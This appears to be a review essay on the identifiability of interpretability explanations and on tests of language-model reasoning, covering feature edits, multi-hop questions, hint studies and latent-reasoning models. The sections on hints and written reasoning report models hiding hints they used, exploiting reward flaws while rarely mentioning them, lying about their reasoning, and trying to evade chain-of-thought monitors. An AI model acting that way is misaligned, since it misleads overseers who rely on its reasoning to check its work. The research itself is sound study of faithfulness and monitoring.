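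The proof uses a general method that also covers ICA. Any two explanations of the same activations are related by a function that converts the concepts of one into those of the other. This function must be compatible with the analyst's assumptions about the concepts and about how they mix. The remaining ambiguity is the set of functions compatible with both. For linear ICA, the method reproduces Comon's result. It works for noiseless mixtures and for some noisy ones, including mixtures with added normal noise of a known size.

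### Recovering the concepts behind one behaviour

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover every concept in the activations. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (2025), Goyal, Daumé and colleagues look only for the concepts that affect a chosen behaviour. Suppose a language model reads short biographies and judges whether each person earns a six-figure salary. It usually says yes for lawyers and no for painters, whatever their gender, but for middle-income occupations it says yes more often for men. This gives four classes of behaviour, which depend on two concepts, occupation and gender.

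The method needs two assumptions:

1. The log odds between any two classes of behaviour are a linear function of the concepts.
2. For each concept, there are two classes such that changing only that concept can move an example from one class to the other, while changing any other single concept cannot.

The second assumption holds in the salary example. Changing only the gender moves a male accountant into the class for female accountants, and changing only the occupation moves him into the class for male lawyers.

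Under the first assumption, a network that learns to predict the classes recovers the concepts up to a linear map and a shift, much as output probabilities determine a language model's final representation. The second assumption removes the mixing that this linear map allows. If each recovered variable mixed occupation and gender, changing one concept would change both variables. Goyal and colleagues therefore also train the network to find pairs of examples from different classes that differ in just one variable. They prove that this recovers the concepts up to order and scale, without labels for occupation or gender.

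In the simplest test, with two artificial factors and a linear mixture, the recovered variables had an average correlation of 0.99 with the true factors. An autoencoder without the additional training scored 0.76, and one that also learned to predict the classes scored 0.60. The advantage was smaller in a harder test with three factors and a nonlinear mixture, where the scores were 0.89, 0.78 and 0.86, in the same order.

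Goyal and colleagues also used real biographies and the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Their method scored 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the better of the two baselines and 0.51 for features from sparse autoencoders. They generated the salary judgements from each person's occupation and gender, so the data met the second assumption by design. The sparse autoencoders were also at a disadvantage because they had not been trained to predict these judgements. They may also divide concepts more finely, for example by representing "Einstein" as a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

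In the refusal study, Goyal and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B harmful prompts, harmless prompts, and prompts that only look harmful. They grouped the prompts by the model's own probability of refusing and had the method learn two variables, without telling it which kind each prompt was. Plots of these variables separated the three kinds. Harmful prompts differed from those that only look harmful mainly in one variable, and the latter differed from harmless prompts mainly in the other. They interpret the variables as harmfulness and topic.

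This is a plausible account of why models refuse some innocent requests, but the evidence for it is limited. The second assumption can't be verified here because nobody knows the true concepts. Goyal and colleagues take the neat plots as a sign that the assumption suits natural data. However, the training favours sets of variables in which two classes differ in only one variable, so we would expect fairly neat plots even if the model's refusals depended on other concepts. A stronger test would change only the "topic" variable in new prompts and check whether refusals change as the account predicts.

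### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Realists hold that a network implements a particular algorithm and that researchers should try to find it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops a theory of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm, partly to guard against "just-so" stories unconnected to the network's workings. The best argument for realism is that explanations that pass the same tests can still predict different results for an untried edit, and the network will respond to that edit in only one way. In the example with units A and B, the circuits with one unit seemed as good as the circuit with both until further edits showed that they were incomplete. A realist therefore treats finding several explanations as a reason to do more experiments. But more interchange tests don't help if any invertible map is allowed, so a realist must also defend a restriction on the maps.

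Others would choose the simplest explanation that fits. Simplicity is one of the usual criteria for choosing between scientific theories that fit the same data. The experiments with alignment maps give a more specific reason to prefer it, since the simplest maps fitted well only after the model had learned the task. But simplicity can't distinguish between explanations that are mirror images of each other. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that we should dismiss an entirely different explanation just because it uses one more unit, and in their experiments neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation.

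Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which use different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Physicists use whichever is more convenient. If every explanation that survives testing leads to the same practical decisions, a pragmatist can choose any of them without loss.

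Joshi and colleagues reply that the advice may no longer be the same when conditions change. Probes and edits that work on one set of prompts often fail on others. Success on a test justifies wider conclusions only if the test has ruled out explanations that would fail elsewhere. A pragmatist can accept this and test the explanation on more varied prompts, but those tests also work by ruling out rival explanations.

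By definition, a quantity can be identifiable even when the full explanation is not, and this offers a way to reduce the disagreement. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit, rather than just one. Researchers could then state whatever those explanations have in common. In all 12 mappings of the XOR network, for example, the second unit in the first layer detects whether both inputs are 1. Researchers could report that even though they could not say which formula the network uses or where all its steps are.

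## Claims about how a language model reasons

Suppose a model answers the question about Dallas after writing "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin". Someone who calls this the model's reasoning could mean that the written step influenced the answer, that the network computed the state on its way to the answer, or that the word "Texas" represents Texas in the model's later computation. Some of these claims can be true when others are false. The network could compute "Austin" before writing anything and then add a sentence that has no effect on the answer. It could also need the sentence only because writing it gives the network more time to compute.

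The claim that a written step influences a model's answer is the easiest to test from outside. A model reads its own text before it produces the next word, so an experimenter can change "Texas" to "California" in that text and see whether the answer changes from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This test can establish influence, which depends only on inputs and outputs, but a lookup table with the same outputs would react in the same way. To show that the network computed which US state was involved, someone has to find a representation of that state in the activations and show that changing it changes the answer.

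The claim about meaning requires the model's answers to stay the same when someone rewords a step and to change when the step's meaning changes. Even then, a private code that matches ordinary English in every tested case would explain the answers equally well, just as a car that confuses pedestrians with red lights still stops when it should.

### Two-step questions answered at once

To study what a network computes without writing out intermediate steps, researchers ask it two-step questions and require an immediate answer. A correct answer may come from a shortcut. For example, when asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model could work out the answer from the year, 1984, or it could output "United States" because Johansson's name often appears near those words.

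Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere tried to exclude such shortcuts by dropping questions whose subject and answer occur together in training text. They counted only questions where the model knew both facts separately. The best models of 2024 correctly answered about 80 per cent of these questions when the intermediate step was a country, but only about 5 per cent when it was a year.

Researchers can also invent the facts, so that no earlier text links the subject to the answer. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o learned invented facts through further training. They failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Success on such a test is strong evidence that the network combined two facts, but failure is harder to interpret because a network may store facts from brief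 further training differently from those it learned originally.

Arbitrary combinations of real facts avoid that problem. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* uses questions such as "Which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Each type of question has many possible answers, so always guessing the most common one would be right less than 5 per cent of the time.

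| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance with four steps. The Gemini figures may be too high, because users can't switch off that model's written reasoning. The test marked any response that included such reasoning as wrong, but the model could occasionally have reasoned in text that the service did not return.

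According to *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning…*, the newer GPT-6 Astra can handle roughly four or five reasoning steps even when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. One suggested reason is looping, or running the same layers several times, which would give a network repeated chances to retrieve a fact.

Smaller models can fail even when the prompt contains all the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, followed by three sentences that each said one person was born in the same year as another, and then asked for someone's birth year. Guessing among the three years would be correct 33.3 per cent of the time. Only the largest transformers reached about 50 per cent accuracy, and most of their advantage over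 guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

Such tests can provide evidence of intermediate steps, even though a table could give the same answers, because they combine the model's outputs with knowledge of its training. If no training text connected Tesla with radon, the model is unlikely to have stored that pair. Adding meaningless text (the numbers from 1 to 300) after each question raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46 to 60 per cent on two-step questions and from 18 to 34 per cent on three-step ones. A stored answer should need little extra processing, so this improvement also suggests intermediate steps. It resembles the response-time evidence that Pylyshyn thought could separate two theories that predict the same answers.

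The tests therefore support the claim that these models combine separately stored facts, but they don't show how a network represents the intermediate number 86. They are also weak evidence about the Dallas question, because "the capital of the state containing" is a much more ordinary relation than the one between Tesla and radon. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) notes that a model might encode such a combined relation without splitting it into steps.

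Finding the intermediate answer in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies in which networks retrieved the right intermediate answer but their later layers often did not use it. However, *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in some tasks where a model must infer a hidden concept from a few examples in the prompt, models identified the concept and then combined it with other information step by step.

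### Replacing "Texas" inside the network

Lindsey and colleagues tested the Dallas question by editing Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal features. They had named each group of features after the kind of text that activates it. They traced one route from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", and another directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

The researchers then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features, which they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland. The question still mentioned Dallas, but the model now answered "Sacramento". Substituting features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople". Replacements that weren't American states needed stronger edits, which suggests that they fitted less naturally into the step that finds a capital.

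Altering the features for the state, while leaving the question unchanged, changed the capital in the answer as the two-step account predicts. This rules out the explanation that the answer came only from a stored link between Dallas and Austin. It is much better evidence for the two-step account than a correct answer or a probe that can detect "Texas" in the activations.

The model also used a direct route, so "first Texas, then Austin" is only part of how it answered. The experiment also doesn't measure how often the model uses the two-step route for other cities. As with any such intervention, a different internal mechanism could pass the same test.

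The label "Texas" needs separate support, because the edit would have the same result if the features meant "has Austin as its state capital". These features are also active in other text about Texas, which favours the label "Texas". A more demanding test would make the same replacement in questions about the governor, the neighbouring states and the largest city. If all the answers switched to those for California, "has Austin as its state capital" would be a poor description of the features.

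### Hints that models use but do not mention

When a model writes out its reasoning, we can check whether the text mentions a known influence on the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned using the hint.

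When a hint in the prompt changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both mentioned it more often than similar models not trained in extended reasoning. Chen and colleagues also trained models on tasks in which a flaw rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

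*Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (William Walden, 2026) reports that models denied relying on hints that had demonstrably affected their answers, even when the instructions directly asked them to report unusual content in the prompt and allowed them to use hints. This suggests that models' failure to disclose hints isn't simply due to nobody asking about them.

Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found inconsistencies without planting hints, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2026). They asked models whether X was greater than Y and, separately, whether Y was greater than X. Some models said yes both times and wrote a plausible argument for each answer. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and the repeated "yes" suggests that something other than the arguments determined the answers. The rate of these inconsistencies was 13 per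 cent for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

The hint experiments identify an influence on the answer from behaviour alone, because the two prompts differ only in the hint. They show that the written reasoning was incomplete, but not that it had no influence on the answer. After reading a hint that favours A, a model may write an argument for A and then choose A partly because of that argument. To test this, an experimenter would have to keep the hint and edit the argument.

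Defenders of written reasoning also reply that a model can copy a hint such as "the answer is A" without working anything out, so it has no need to write about it. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues studied harmful tasks that were too hard for the models to do without writing, and found that the models had much more difficulty hiding what they were doing. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, accepts this point but argues that written text is generally a poor guide to a network's reasoning. The low rate at which models mention hints is therefore weak evidence about tasks that require long written calculations, though it does show that a clean written argument can omit a simple cause of the answer.

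### Training on the wrong traces

*Beyond Semantics* (Kaya Stechly, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the content of a written step matters at all, using small transformers trained from scratch to find paths through mazes. In the training data, a *trace* comes before each path and records the steps that a standard search algorithm called A\* takes to solve the maze. The rules of A\* are exact, so a program could check every step the models wrote.

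Models trained on correct traces often found a valid path after writing an invalid trace. Stechly and colleagues then trained a model on mazes that were each paired with the trace from a different maze. This model solved about half of the new mazes of the kind it was trained on, roughly as many as the model trained on correct traces. It did better than the correct-trace model on some kinds of maze that neither had seen in training.

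These results count against the natural reading of the traces, which is that the model improved because it had learned to carry out A\* in writing. If it had, traces about the wrong maze should have ruined its performance. Kambhampati and colleagues have argued more generally that researchers should stop calling such text "thoughts", since the name encourages people to trust an answer because of a trace that may be unrelated to it.

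It is less clear why the traces helped. Wang distinguishes three possible sources of improvement: the content of the text, the network's internal states, and the extra computation from producing more tokens. A mismatched trace still provides the extra computation. Reading the numbers 1 to 300 improved Gemini 3 Pro's performance, which shows that large models can benefit from meaningless text too.

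The maze result may not apply to ordinary language models. The maze models had never learned a language in which the symbols had another use, and training on mismatched traces taught them not to rely on the content. A language model has been trained on the word "Texas" in many contexts before it writes the word in an answer. The experiment shows that traces can be useful without meaning what they appear to mean, but it doesn't measure how often that happens elsewhere.

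In some systems, the answer depends by design on what the model writes, as when a model writes an equation and a separate program solves it. For ordinary written reasoning, Wang asks for an experiment that changes the content of a relevant step while keeping the amount of computation fixed. The answer should change to match, and meaningless text of the same length should work less well than the original step. Most existing studies don't meet this standard, because adding written reasoning changes both the content and the amount of computation.

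### Models that reason in hidden vectors

Some models replace written reasoning steps with a short series of vectors. After reading the question, the model feeds the activations from its last layer back in as if they were the next word. It repeats this a fixed number of times, often six, and then writes the answer. Two widely studied versions are Coconut, which replaces written steps with vectors in stages during training, and CODI, which trains its vectors to have the same effect on the model as written reasoning.

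These reasoning steps are vectors, which nobody can read directly, so researchers have looked for patterns in them. The Coconut paper tests its model on questions about which category something belongs to, where the facts form a branching graph. It reports that the vectors represented several branches at once and that the model then narrowed them down, as in a breadth-first search. The CODI paper identifies the intermediate results of arithmetic problems in its model's vectors and compares them to notes on a scratchpad.

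Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, looked for the same patterns in control models. One control followed Coconut's training stages but replaced the vectors with fixed, learned tokens, so nothing fed back from one step to the next. This control showed the same search pattern. Another version of Coconut kept the feedback but mixed up the training stages, and it showed the reverse pattern, with the correct branches becoming less likely at later steps. The pattern therefore seems to depend on the order of training rather than on a search made possible by feedback.

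The arithmetic results were similar. The control without feedback contained correct intermediate results more often than CODI did. A model trained only to write out its reasoning also showed part of CODI's pattern. According to the paper's introduction, the patterns appear even in untrained models, but in its results the original GPT-2 showed almost none of either pattern. The evidence against the earlier interpretations comes from models trained in other ways on the same tasks.

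Aswal and colleagues next removed the hidden steps altogether and measured accuracy.

| Model | Graph task, with steps | Graph task, without | Arithmetic, with steps | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, stages mixed up | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control without feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

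Coconut did almost as well on the graph task without the vectors that supposedly carried out its search. On arithmetic it did much worse without them, while the version with mixed-up stages did better. But steps that a model can do without may still influence it. Aswal and colleagues found directions in the graph models' vectors that could change the answer if amplified enough, so they treat influence as a matter of degree. Their main experiments used GPT-2, a small model, with six hidden steps, and larger models may behave differently.

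### Evidence for readable hidden steps

Other studies from 2026 are more optimistic, at least about arithmetic. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) give the example of someone who solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The expected steps are 30, 40 and 70. When they converted Coconut's vectors into words with the model's own output layer, these three numbers appeared in that order.

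In the tested versions of Coconut and CODI, a search of the models' vectors found a complete set of expected steps in 65 to 93 per cent of correctly answered problems and 24 to 36 per cent of incorrectly answered ones. It found steps borrowed from other problems only 2 to 8 per cent of the time, so it wasn't simply finding whatever it looked for. For the high figures, however, the search could take some numbers from the question. When it had to find every number in the vectors, the rate for three of the four models fell to between 8 and 17 per cent.

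Dilgren and Wiegreffe also changed numbers in the question and checked whether the decoded results changed to match. For the smaller version of Coconut, they recovered a chain of steps in 93 per cent of correct answers if each step had to pass one of three such checks, and in 67 per cent if it had to pass all three. These checks show that the decoded number depends on the right parts of the question, but not that the answer depends on the decoded number, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe call the evidence correlational. On two logic tasks, they too found that the models almost never needed their hidden steps.

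Liang and Pan (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* because they edited the activations. They trained a three-layer CODI model to multiply two numbers, add 1, and take the remainder after dividing by 50, then repeat these steps with the result and a third number. With inputs 6, 9 and 7, the intermediate value is 5, the remainder from 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, and the answer is 5 × 7 + 1 = 36.

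The intermediate value was readable in all six hidden steps. Liang and Pan then ran the model with a wrong second number and restored activations from a correct run. Restoring them just before the first hidden step brought accuracy back to 100 per cent. Recovery was about 80 per cent at the first hidden step and about 70 per cent in the earlier layers at the second, but there was none at later steps. The value therefore remained readable at positions where restoring activations no longer helped. The third number affected the answer directly, through a separate route.

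In another test, they inserted activations from a problem with the same third number but a different intermediate value. This changed the model's answer, mainly at the early positions. Those positions may hold the intermediate value, but the result would be the same if they held the first two numbers, with the multiplication still to be done. Inserting activations from a problem with different inputs but the same intermediate value would help distinguish these explanations. The inputs 2 and 27 also give 5, so if the early positions hold only the intermediate value, swapping the activations there should leave the answer at 36.

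With four or more rounds of multiplication, only the last one or two intermediate values were readable. The signs of step-by-step work also largely disappeared when Liang and Pan replaced the divisor, 50, with a prime number. They point out that when the divisor isn't prime, different values often give the same remainder after multiplication. For instance, multiplying 1, 6 or 11 by 10 and dividing by 50 leaves a remainder of 10. The model can then discard most of the earlier information. With a prime divisor, multiplying by anything except zero keeps all the values distinct, so the model has to retain more.

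The evidence from larger models is mixed. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied models with up to 8 billion parameters and concluded that the vectors are faithful, compressed versions of written steps. A linear map could turn the vectors into close matches for the activations of a model that reasons in writing. Small edits designed to favour the correct answer changed the model's response in 21.5 or 24.1 per cent of cases, depending on the method.

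Those edits show that the vectors can steer the answer, but not what they mean, since edits chosen in this way would work on almost any influential part of a network. Removing all the vectors changed only 10.7 per cent of answers. Chang and colleagues also moved the whole series of vectors from one problem to another, which changed 2.5 per cent of answers, whereas moving written reasoning changed 95 per cent. They emphasise that the moved vectors often nudged the model towards the other problem's answer, but the written steps had far more influence in this comparison.

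Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set one hidden vector at a time to zero. For several models this changed 10 to 20 per cent or more of arithmetic answers, but it usually changed less than 10 per cent of answers to common-sense questions. They also traced how a change at one step affected later ones. In written reasoning, most of the influence passed from each step to the next, but in hidden reasoning it often skipped steps. Decoded values such as 30, 40 and 70 may therefore look like a chain even when the influence between the vectors follows another path.

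### Identifying the structure of written traces

In one setting, a theorem shows that hidden reasoning steps can be recovered from what a model writes. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats a written solution as the product of hidden choices. Some choices select a skill, such as substituting one expression into another. Others select a *routing mechanism*, which determines which earlier results the skill uses. Higher-level choices, such as an overall strategy, govern lower-level ones, and the lowest level produces the words.

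Their theorem compares two such descriptions that both meet its conditions. If the two give the same probabilities for every possible trace, their hidden choices are the same except for the names of the options. This is label switching again, now at every level of a hierarchy. The main conditions are:

1. Every choice leaves at least one cue in the text that reflects no other choice and has more possible forms than the choice has options.
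2. Different options have different consequences for the rest of the trace, and the same option has recognisably the same consequences wherever it occurs.
3. The probabilities contain no coincidences that hide a connection or imitate a simpler structure.
4. No two choices are connected to exactly the same parts of the model, and nobody has split one choice into several without need.
5. Each choice is a definite function of the text or choices directly below it, and makes no finer distinctions than its role requires.

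Suppose a solution begins with 2(x + 3) = 14. If the next line is x + 3 = 7, the writer chose to divide first, and if it is 2x + 6 = 14, the writer chose to expand. The second line indicates which choice the writer made, and each choice leads to different later lines.

The proof starts with a table of how often each form of a cue occurs with each version of the rest of the trace, holding fixed any other text that bears on the same choice. If the cue is connected to the rest only through a choice with k options, the table is a mixture of k simpler tables in which the cue and the rest are independent. Latent class models make the same assumption, and the proof uses it to locate hidden choices. The proof then groups pieces of text that have the same implications for the rest of the trace. Each group is one option, much as Myhill and Nerode defined a state by the continuations that can follow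 it. The recovered choices are the observations for the next level up.

The theorem concerns the traces, not the network that wrote them. Under the fifth condition, the hidden choices are summaries of the text, so two systems that write the same traces with the same probabilities must have the same choices, even if one is a network that performs the algebra and the other is a table of finished solutions. A maze model that wrote perfect A\* traces might yield the choices A\* makes, even if its final path didn't depend on them. If a model took its answer from a hint and wrote ordinary algebra around it, the method could recover "divide first" without revealing the hint.

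The theorem also assumes that we know the probability of every trace, but training examples often show only one standard solution to each problem. Kong and colleagues prove that such examples can't reveal choices that occur only in the missing solutions. They argue that reinforcement learning helps because a model tries other solutions and receives a reward for the ones that work.

One experiment tested whether a model can combine skills in new ways, using string-editing problems built from 24 skills and 10 routing mechanisms. After training on example solutions with three steps, a model solved 4.8 per cent of new four-step problems. Reinforcement learning on single skills raised this to 14.8 per cent, and reinforcement learning on three-step problems raised it to 42.6 per cent. The gain suggests that the model learned something it could reuse in new combinations. But accuracy can't show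 whether the network stores the skills as separate modules. Finding that out would require the same kinds of internal test that were used on the "Texas" features.

The table lists the evidence each of the three claims needs and the main rival that could remain even after someone has collected it.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Rival left standing |
|---|---|---|
| A written step influenced the answer | The answer changes when only the content of the step changes, with the amount of computation held fixed | Another cause that the text omits, such as a hint, did most of the work |
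| The network computed the named value | Replacing the value in the activations changes every answer that should depend on it, and matched controls don't show the same effect | A different internal quantity that agrees with the named value in all the tested cases |
| The step means what its words say | Answers survive rewording, follow changes in meaning, and continue to do so in new tasks | A private code that matches ordinary usage wherever anyone has tested it |
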